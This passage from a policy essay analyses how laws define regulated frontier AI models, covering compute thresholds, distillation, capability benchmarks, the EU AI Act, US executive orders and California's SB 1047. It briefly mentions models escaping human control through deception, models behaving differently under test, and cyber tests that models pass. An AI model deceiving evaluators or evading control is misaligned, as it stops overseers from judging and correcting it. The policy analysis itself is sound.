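|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
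| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10²² | 10 months |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

If the compute needed to train a model of this kind fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would have dropped below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in late 2025. With a sixfold annual fall, this would have happened in early 2025, before most of the Act's rules for such models applied.

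The last row is not believable as a three-year forecast, because 4.6 × 10²⁰ is less than the usual estimates for GPT-2, which was released in 2019. Catch-up progress is probably fastest soon after someone shows that a thing can be done, and slows later. Unlike the other estimates, the catch-up estimate also includes whatever followers gain by copying the leaders or training on their outputs. A regulator worried that a dangerous ability will spread to models below the threshold should still take it seriously, because copying can spread the ability too.

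A fixed threshold can still catch new abilities when they first appear, as long as the leading developers keep using more compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that compute for the largest models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. A threshold at 10²⁶ can therefore be good at catching the first model with a new ability but bad at catching later ones, which may be in the hands of less careful people.

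One proposed remedy is to count "effective compute", which adjusts the total for better methods. If a model performs as well as one trained by older methods with four times the compute, its effective compute is four times its actual compute. Calculating this requires choosing a test and measuring the model's performance on it, so the result is only as reliable as the test, and nobody can know it before training. Heim and Koessler think companies can use the measure internally but advise regulators against it for now.

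### Capability that the count leaves out

Distillation lets a developer start from the results of somebody else's large training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had used its large reasoning model, R1, to help produce about 800,000 worked examples, and had fine-tuned several smaller models on them. One was a model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, whose original training on 18 trillion tokens took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. After the fine-tuning, it beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model without the worked examples from R1, and got worse results.

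The small model stays below every threshold now in force for frontier models, because the counting rules leave out the compute used to train the parent model it was distilled from. But since distillation needs a parent, if a dangerous ability first appears in a model above the threshold, the regulator has some warning before distilled copies appear below it. The regulator can then ask that model's developer to watch for people collecting its outputs in bulk.

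Inference compute gives less warning because users can add it themselves. A model uses more of it when it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best attempt. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 10% of independent attempts, and the user can tell which attempts worked. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Repeated attempts make the model a fairly reliable attacker without changing its training compute.

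The extra inference compute is also small compared with training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites figures of 3 × 10²³ FLOP for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for a single inference step. A million such steps would take a millionth of the training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to inference.

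Adding inference compute to the count would not help much, because the total mostly measures a model's popularity. A popular model answers hundreds of millions of people, so its total inference compute can exceed its training compute many times over without any single answer getting better. The compute used on one task would be more informative, but a user can change it at any time. Testers can more easily account for inference by giving the model plenty of time and many attempts.

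In 2024 it was still reasonable to treat these techniques as a modest correction. Heim and Koessler wrote that enhancements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from the same year, said that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. By January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* used pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and inference compute had grown in importance.

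GPT-5 is the clearest exception to the older pattern. OpenAI released it in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5, and it was much better at mathematics and coding. OpenAI did not publish the training compute of either model, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably taken less. If so, a threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the stronger GPT-5. A threshold of 10²⁵ would very probably have covered both, so the case is much weaker evidence against low thresholds than against those set close to the largest models.

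The training compute count leaves out even more when a developer publishes a model's parameters. Users can then fine-tune the model and run as much inference as they can pay for without regulators seeing it, while the original developer's count stays the same.

### Narrow biological models

A general threshold is even less suited to specialised biology tools, such as programs that predict the shape of a protein. Heim and Koessler say that these tools take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, that there is little research on how they scale, and that data quality matters much more to what they can do. A threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ would miss nearly all of them.

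Executive Order 14110 tried to solve this with a separate biological threshold of 10²³. By mid-2024 one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had exceeded it about sixfold, and many others were within a factor of ten of it. Hooker thought these models posed no clearly greater risk than earlier ones, which would make the threshold too broad. It was also easy to avoid, because a developer could keep biological sequences just under half of the training data. Two models she names, Galactica-120B and a version of Llama adapted for molecules, could work with biological sequences but would probably not have counted as biological models.

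A regulator with a threshold of 10²³ operations would also have to deal with many academic laboratories, because a run of that size cost about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, which a university department could afford. The number of operations is weak evidence of which laboratories have built something dangerous. For these tools, a drafter would do better to start from the data or from what the model can do.

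### How many models lie above each line

xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many more models would exceed that level. It forecast spending on the largest training run, converted that spending into operations, and assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below the largest much as it had been since 2010.

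| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ by 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: recent trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

These totals cover only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or attract many users or citations. They also count each large training run once, however many later versions a developer makes from it. For example, DeepSeek's R1 and V3 count as a single model because R1 started from V3. The totals would be larger under a law that treats fine-tuned versions as separate models.

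*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a median forecast of 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306, compared with a median of 81 above 10²⁶. Its forecasters used Epoch's data, so the two projections are not independent. The comparison between thresholds is still useful to a drafter because a threshold ten times lower catches only about twice as many models, which is a fairly small increase for a much wider margin.

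People often cite these projections as evidence of over-inclusion, but a long list of models is not necessarily a list of harmless ones. Suppose efficiency keeps rising 3 times a year. A developer who uses 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2030 would then get about what 10²⁹ would have bought with the methods of October 2023. If models at that level are dangerous, there will simply be a lot of dangerous models, and the regulator will need more staff. For a law meant only to monitor unfamiliar models, the fixed threshold would still become over-inclusive. (Cheaper chips matter less than one might expect here. If the price of computing halves every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler report, a $70 million run takes about seven years to fall to $7 million.)

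A compute threshold will certainly catch some models that pose little risk, because a developer can waste a great deal of compute on poor data. Hooker points out that a model covering many languages needs more compute to perform equally well in each, so a single threshold penalises developers who serve smaller languages. It is hard to say how common such cases are. When developers don't publish their compute, Epoch AI looks for models above 10²⁵ FLOP partly by searching for high benchmark scores. This search would tend to overlook large models with poor scores, so the data probably overstate how well compute predicts capability.

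### Compute as a first filter

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus among researchers on compute thresholds. Some support them if governments design them well, some want to avoid them, and others would combine them with more direct measures of risk. The first and third positions are close, because Heim and Koessler, who support thresholds, also say that nobody should use compute alone, so the main disagreement is between these two camps and Hooker.

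Hooker concludes that compute thresholds as governments have written them are shortsighted and likely to fail. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can pose very different risks if only one has had safety training. Risk also depends on the tools and other models a developer connects to a model, which training compute doesn't measure. She thinks fixed thresholds work for things like birth weight, which follow a stable bell curve, but for AI she would use a threshold that moves each year and a score built from several measures. The bell curve seems irrelevant, since a speed limit would work just as well if drivers' speeds were distributed differently. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) puts the objection better, arguing that medical and aviation thresholds work because good evidence links the measure to the harm. Cohere develops language models and Hooker led its research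 lab, so the company had an interest in the outcome, but the argument is sound.

Hooker also complained in July 2024 that no existing model met the American threshold and only a handful met the European one, so the rules did not address the harms of models already in use. Models have since met the American threshold.

Heim and Koessler reply that a compute threshold should only pick out models for closer study, and that Hooker judges it as if it had a larger role. The results of that study would decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. The executive order fits this approach because it mostly required reports. Heim and Koessler compare the approach with American assessments of contaminated land, in which officials study a site in detail only if the concentration of a pollutant exceeds a set level. Transformer adds that without a filter of this kind, every start-up would have to pay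 for expensive tests, and regulators would require thousands of tests on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

Testing only the models above a compute threshold works well against over-inclusion, because harmless models that pass can be exempted, but much less well against under-inclusion, because models below the threshold are never tested. Suppose the threshold catches 8 of 10 dangerous models and the tests identify 90% of the dangerous models tested. Together they find 72%. Better tests could raise that to 80% at most, whereas lowering the threshold to catch all ten would raise it to 90% with the same tests.

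A threshold that serves as a filter should therefore be lower than one that decides everything by itself. In 2024 Heim and Koessler described a threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, just below the leading models of the day, as a very cautious choice with the largest margin of safety and the most unnecessary work. Distillation and inference compute have made that caution easier to justify. By contrast, Transformer suggested raising the threshold whenever a new generation of models proved safe, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. Raising it makes sense if the only aim is to notice new abilities when they first appear, but a higher threshold would miss models that acquire those abilities later with less compute.

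The filter argument justifies some duties better than others. It supports a duty to notify the government before a large run, since compute is the only measurable property of the model at that point. It also supports duties to test the model and assess its risks, because these produce the missing information. Security against theft is harder to justify, because it can be expensive and a developer has to arrange it before anyone knows whether the model is worth protecting. Heim and Koessler accept it as a precaution, provided the developer can relax it if the tests find nothing dangerous. That seems right, since nobody can undo a theft if tests later find the model dangerous.

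The argument doesn't support basing a release ban, a permanent licence or an expensive safeguard on the compute count alone, because the count is only the first stage of assessment. Heim and Koessler make an exception for rules with very high thresholds that affect only a few rich companies, such as a requirement that large computing providers check who their customers are. They also think the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks lets codes of practice match safeguards to test results. If the codes didn't do this, the EU would be relying on the 10²⁵ threshold more than the evidence justifies.

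The argument also doesn't support treating a model below the threshold as safe. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could use high compute as one sign that a developer should have foreseen some harm. Low compute doesn't show that the harm was unforeseeable, because a model trained with little compute may still be risky if it was distilled from a larger model, uses a lot of compute at inference or is specialised for biology. Privacy breaches, copyright infringement and discrimination in hiring can come from models of any size, so low compute is a poor reason to exempt anyone from rules about them. It is also a poor reason to exempt developers from reporting serious incidents. Once an incident has happened, the regulator no longer needs to predict which models might cause one, and an incident involving a model below the threshold would be useful evidence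 that the threshold is too high.

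## Defining the class by what models can do

A compute threshold depends on compute predicting capability and on capability predicting danger. A drafter can remove the first dependency by writing the capability into the definition. The law would then cover a small distilled model with a dangerous capability and exclude a large model that lacked one despite the compute used to train it.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* distinguishes capability definitions that give exact criteria for measurement from those that describe the capability in general terms and leave someone else to measure it later. According to the paper, exact criteria are likely to appear mainly in agency regulations, which are easier to change, and general descriptions mainly in statutes. The American and European texts have so far used general descriptions, which leave most of the difficult choices to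 officials.

### Three kinds of capability threshold

A definition can use an absolute test score, performance relative to the best models, or the ability to do a named dangerous task. These three definitions can cover nearly the same models in the year a law passes, then differ widely in which models they cover a year later. Suppose models A, B and C score 40, 55 and 60 on a test, the next year's models D, E and F score 58, 75 and 90, and any model that scores 57 or more can do a certain dangerous task.

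| Threshold | Models covered in year 1 | Models covered in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute: a score of 50 or more | B, C | B, C, D, E, F |
| Relative: at least 90% of the best score | B, C | F |
| Named task: the model can do it | C | C, D, E, F |

In the second year, the absolute threshold wrongly covers B and misses nothing. The relative threshold has risen from 54 to 81, so it misses C, D and E. C has left the class even though it can still do everything it could a year earlier. The named task produces no errors, but only because the example assumes somebody knows which models can do the task.

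A relative threshold also covers the best models of the day however weak they are, so in 2019 it would have covered GPT-2. It makes a developer's duties depend on what its rivals have released by the time it finishes a training run, which it cannot know when it starts. These faults are tolerable in a law meant to monitor unfamiliar models but serious in one meant to control a dangerous ability.

A rule can also set an absolute score by reference to the models of a particular year, as an early version of California's SB 1047 did with 2024 models.

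### Named tasks in Executive Order 14110

The main definition in Executive Order 14110 required a "dual-use foundation model" to meet structural conditions and to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and escaping human control through deception or concealment. Because these were only examples, an official could have added others.

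In substance, the definition also covered a model that someone could easily modify to reach that level. This matters because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can often train the refusals away. An official has to decide what counts as easy, and many cases fall between an afternoon of fine-tuning, which presumably counts, and a second full training run, which presumably does not.

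In the weapons example, a model makes the task easier for non-experts only if they do better with it than with a search engine and a library, so a proper test must compare a group with the model to a group without it. Suppose 10% of the people without the model complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and 16% of those with it do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 490 people in each group. The result would apply to only one model and one task, and they would still have to decide whether six percentage points is "substantial".

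No official had to make these decisions for the order's reporting duty, because the compute placeholder was still in use when the government rescinded the order.

### The best models as a yardstick in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses a relative threshold. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 calls for officials to evaluate these capabilities with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), but it does not name a benchmark or a score.

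The definition doesn't specify whether a model has to match the most advanced models in every capability or just one. An excellent translation model qualifies if one is enough, but perhaps no model qualifies if it has to be every capability, since the best model at programming may not be the best at biology. The definition also doesn't specify how close a model must come to "match" another, or how many models count as the most advanced. In the six-model example, a model must score 90 if only F counts as most advanced, but 75 is enough if both E and F do.

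In practice the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP spares the Commission from answering these questions for most large models. They matter for a model below that figure, which the Commission can designate if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for that decision:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
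- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

Only the fifth criterion is plainly about capability. The first three are inputs to training, and the last two measure popularity, with the same figure for business users as the Digital Markets Act. Popularity is reasonable to consider if the worry is that one faulty model could disrupt thousands of businesses at once, but it is little help in judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. As with the American tax authority's fourteen characteristics of a church, no criterion is decisive and none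 is given a weight, so a developer can read the whole annex and still not know whether its model is in the class.

### Order 14409 and the classified benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

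The procedure for covered models is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. A draft set the window at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Section 3 also rules out its use as authority for a compulsory licence.

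The order therefore specifies only that the threshold concerns cyber capability and leaves the rest to officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and warns that the framework will have gaps if officials draw the criteria narrowly or if major developers decline to take part. Hess reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) that what counts as a frontier model was still unclear three days before the August deadline.

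The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said it would not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

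The reported exemption for open models is hard to justify as part of a capability definition. Dahlkamp and colleagues point out that open models do not yet match the top American ones. As long as that holds, open models will fall below the threshold and won't need an exemption. The exemption matters only once an open model passes the cyber threshold, which is the worst time to apply it, because the developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded or stop them from removing its safeguards. A better argument for the exemption would be that many strong open models come from Chinese developers, who are unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA, so a review would burden only their American competitors.

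Little more has emerged since August. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies and that the agency wants access to "all" models. If it got that access, the threshold would matter less. In September, a coalition of left- and right-wing groups called on the government to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

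Later federal measures have not filled this gap. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December they agreed dates for some of these controls and audits, including hiring an external auditor by the end of the year. The accord covers only the companies that signed it. A separate order of 29 September told the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days. But *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the term is for now just a new name for artificial intelligence, so the order concerns a much larger class than frontier models.

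### Whether a capability test looks at content

A general capability score is nearly content-neutral, since an official can apply it without asking whether the model is good at chemistry or chess. The AI Act's relative definition is also neutral in this way. But someone has to choose and weight the tests, and in doing so decides which abilities matter. Suppose model X scores 90 in coding and 50 in languages, and model Y scores 60 and 85. With equal weights, X averages 70 and Y 72.5. If coding counts for 60%, X gets 74 and Y gets 70. A threshold of 72 therefore covers only Y under the first weighting and only X under the second.

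Executive Order 14110's named tasks and order 14409's cyber benchmark are substantive criteria, even when the result is expressed as a number. A score of 80% on a test of breaking into computers is a threshold test in form, and an official can apply it mechanically once it exists, but it covers a model because of the subject the model is good at. Drafters choose such criteria because they are closer to the harm. A general score does not distinguish a model that is good at writing novels from one that is good at hacking, and only the hacking ability gives the NSA a reason to take an interest.

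A capability test fits more closely only the harm that the drafter has named. Theo Bearman, a researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, wants the assessment to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and the ability to speed up AI research. Otherwise, he argues, the government may not see those risks until they materialise. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. A general threshold might catch it, because strong general models tend to be good at many subjects.

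A cyber criterion can also cover models for their useful abilities, because defenders look for the same software flaws as attackers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it sells mainly to security professionals and developers, scored 88.2% on finding flaws, 71% on fixing them and 54.8% on exploiting them. These are Google's own figures, reported in Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding*. A legal threshold of 60% would put the model in the class if the law tested finding or fixing flaws, but not if it tested exploiting them. Exploiting flaws is closest to the harm, but a model that only finds them also helps an attacker who can exploit them.

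A criterion based on what a model can do gives developers a better incentive than a compute count. A developer can get below a compute threshold without making its model safer, but it can get below a threshold that accurately measures cyber capability only by making the model worse at cyberattacks, which is roughly the law's purpose.

In religion cases, content-neutral tests keep officials from favouring the beliefs they like. A cyber benchmark doesn't involve judging beliefs, so the argument for neutrality is weaker here. The comparable danger is favouritism towards some companies, which a subject-neutral test does little to prevent if nobody can see how officials apply it. A published hacking test would constrain them more than a secret test of general ability.

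### How far a score can be trusted

A capability score depends on both the model and the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the programs that pass a model its inputs and carry out its actions. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A legal threshold of 80% would include the model in the regulated class only if it were tested with the second harness.

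The law should use different scores for different kinds of threshold. A relative threshold needs scores from the standard harness, because a ranking is fair only if every model is tested with the same one. A threshold for a dangerous ability should use scores from the best harness available, because an attacker will use it. A regulator that used scores from a public ranking in a safety rule would therefore tend to underestimate what determined users can do.

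Other measures depend on calculations that become unreliable at high levels of capability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. It times people on a set of tasks, records which ones the model completes, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. If the model completes nearly all the tasks, including the longest, the data barely constrain where that crossing lies. METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 included values of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, and METR did not consider them robust. It had already warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A regulator applying a 40-hour threshold could not have classified this model with any confidence.

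Chance can also affect whether a model near the threshold is covered. Suppose a law covers models that score at least 50% on a test of 100 tasks, and a model's true success rate is 52%. In a single run, it has about a 31% chance of scoring below 50%. If the developer can run the test three times and report the result it prefers, that chance rises to about 67%. The rule therefore has to specify the number of runs and how their results count, which no statute or order discussed here does.

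The benchmark itself can be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score could partly reflect memorization. If a statute had adopted this benchmark, it would have remained the legal test after experts had given up on it.

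A benchmark can also become too easy before it has been of much use in regulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A threshold based on this test would have gone from covering none of OpenAI's models to covering every new one in a single generation. Once all new models pass, a regulator can no longer use the test to identify the most dangerous one.

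Even this result needs careful interpretation. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a setup error gave the models more access to the network's internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not show that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than they showed. But twelve successes in a row do not establish near-perfect reliability, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would achieve this in about one in 20 sets of twelve attempts. To show with the same confidence that a model succeeds at least 90% of the time, AISI would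 need 29 straight successes.

Models may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

All these results come too late for duties that start before training, such as protecting the run against theft. Testing partly trained versions would help, and order 14409 allows a developer to approach the government while a model is under development. But the order's access window is counted back from a release to trusted partners. Joe O'Brien, in the IAPS commentary, points out that companies use their strongest models internally first and may never release some of them, and he wants the NSA to assess those too. His colleague Bearman adds that outside testers have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

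### June 2026, without a published line

The US government began restricting models before it had a capability threshold. In April, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The White House asked the company not to extend access to more customers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* observed that the White House had no specific authority to block a release and "no concrete thresholds" for doing so.

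On 12 June, ten days after order 14409 disclaimed compulsory licensing, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to take them off the market (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the government, claiming that losing the models threatened its existence. Parts of the NSA also lost Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*), although order 14409 had just put the agency's director in charge of deciding which models were dangerous.

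OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was next. The company had planned an open launch, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* cites a report of a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". The government approved the broad release on 8 July, 12 days after the limited release began.

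OpenAI could not have checked beforehand whether GPT-5.6 would need this treatment, because there was no standard to check it against. For the same reason, nobody outside the government can say whether the delay was an error. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to get into Zero Energy, which suggests that it was not much of a threat to a well-defended network, but it might still have been a threat to the many badly defended ones. To judge the delay, one would need to know which networks the government meant to protect and how reliable an attack had to be to matter.

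Even critics of the process see a case for acting. Hashim thought clumsy government intervention was better than none. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning advocacy group Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A 12-day delay is also a small burden if the model really was dangerous. Withdrawing models that customers already relied on was more disruptive, and a published threshold would have let Anthropic and those customers prepare for it.

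### Keeping the threshold secret

The official threshold that followed is still not public. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) opposes the arrangement but gives the main reason for classifying the benchmark, which is that foreign adversaries could otherwise work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Secrecy also keeps the test valid. SWE-bench Verified lost much of its value partly because models had seen its problems, and a developer who knew the questions in a hacking test could train a model to fail those specific questions.

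Developers are affected first. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns its clients that they may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. The public also had no chance to comment on the criteria, as it normally would on a federal standard. Hickok adds that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, and that smaller companies and academics cannot tell how consistently the NSA applies the test. Foreign developers have a further reason not to take part, since they would have to hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

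Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use its involvement in choosing early partners as a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress raises a similar concern with a hypothetical in which one political party gets early access to a model before an election and the other does not. Neither offers evidence that officials have applied the threshold unfairly, but outsiders would have trouble finding any. The order creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

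The case for secrecy is convincing for the test questions and the details of particular attacks, but much weaker for the rest of the definition. The government could publish the kinds of task it tests, the tools it gives the model, the number of runs, the pass mark and the deadline for a decision without revealing any software flaws. A developer could then run a similar test and reasonably estimate whether its model meets the definition.

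Publishing the pass mark would make it easier for companies to aim just below it, but participating companies can probably learn it anyway. The order lets them ask whether a model is covered and lets officials share assessments with them. A company could submit versions of a model with different scores, each time choosing a score halfway between the highest that was not covered and the lowest that was. On a 100-point scale, five submissions would narrow the pass mark to a range of about three points. Secrecy would then mostly keep the pass mark from small developers who had never submitted anything.

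## Combining conditions and testing the definition on real models

Drafters usually put several conditions in one definition because a compute count misses a distilled model that a capability test would catch, and a capability test, unlike a compute count, can't be used before training. They have to decide whether to join the conditions with "and" or with "or".

Requiring a model to meet both of two conditions shrinks the class, so it includes fewer harmless models but also misses some dangerous ones. If either condition is enough, the class grows and includes more of both. Suppose again that 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a legislature has two tests that each catch 8 of the 10 dangerous models and 12 of the 90 harmless ones. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the average results are as follows.

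| Definition | Dangerous models caught | Wrongly caught | Wrongly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Both tests ("and") | 6.4 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Either test ("or") | 9.6 | 22.4 | 0.4 |

If a miss does *k* times as much harm as a wrongful catch, "and" does the least harm when *k* is below 6.5, and "or" does the least when it is above. One test alone is never the best choice with these numbers. Real tests overlap, though. For example, compute and training cost rise together, so adding a cost condition to a compute condition changes the class much less than one would expect from the table.

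Joining many conditions with "and" is risky because a dangerous model falls outside the definition if it fails any one of them. The main definition in Executive Order 14110 combined four structural conditions with a fifth, high performance at dangerous tasks. If each condition independently excluded 5% of dangerous models, the definition would miss 23% of them. Its minimum of tens of billions of parameters excluded any dangerous model small enough to run on a laptop.

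The EU's AI Act joins its conditions with both "and" and "or". A general-purpose model is in the class if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and its developer fails to rebut the presumption that it belongs there, or if the Commission designates it.

### Two versions of California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 shows the effect of changing the connective in a definition, because the legislature rewrote the bill's definition within a few months. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* sets out both versions. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with that much in 2024. The second condition was meant to cover later models that performed as well with less compute.

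After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly dropped the clause in the May version that covered capable models below the compute threshold, and added a cost condition. The final version covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, which excluded models that exceeded the compute threshold but were cheap to train.

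The May clause was in effect a compute threshold that fell as methods improved, more than a capability test, because it was based on the performance one could expect from a given amount of compute. Its reference point was also awkward, because no known model had passed 10²⁶ by the end of 2024. A developer applying the clause that year would have had to estimate the performance of a model that nobody had released.

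Figures from the earlier sections give an estimate of the compute needed to enter the class under each version. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the May version's threshold after *t* years is 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ operations. If a run of 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million in 2024, as Heim and Koessler estimated, and the price of computing halves every 2.1 years, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10²⁶ × 2^(t/2.1) operations.

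| | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May version ("or") | 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²³ |
| Final version ("and") | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 7.4 × 10²⁶ |

The two versions differ by a factor of about 1,800 after five years. The second row's starting point is uncertain. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the 2024 cost of such a run above $100 million. If so, the cost condition would have excluded nothing at first and had an effect only later. The direction is the same with either starting point.

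By the end of 2029, a run at the May version's threshold would cost about $55,000, so the bill would cover university departments. Whether that makes it over-inclusive depends on whether the law is meant to monitor unfamiliar models or to control dangerous ones.

The final version let a state agency replace the compute threshold from 2027, but only a new statute could change the $100 million cost threshold. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to cover efficient models, the cost condition would still have excluded them. When a model must meet every condition in a definition, a fixed condition limits what an official can do by adjusting the others. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so nobody tested either version in practice.

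### Revenue and cost conditions in state law

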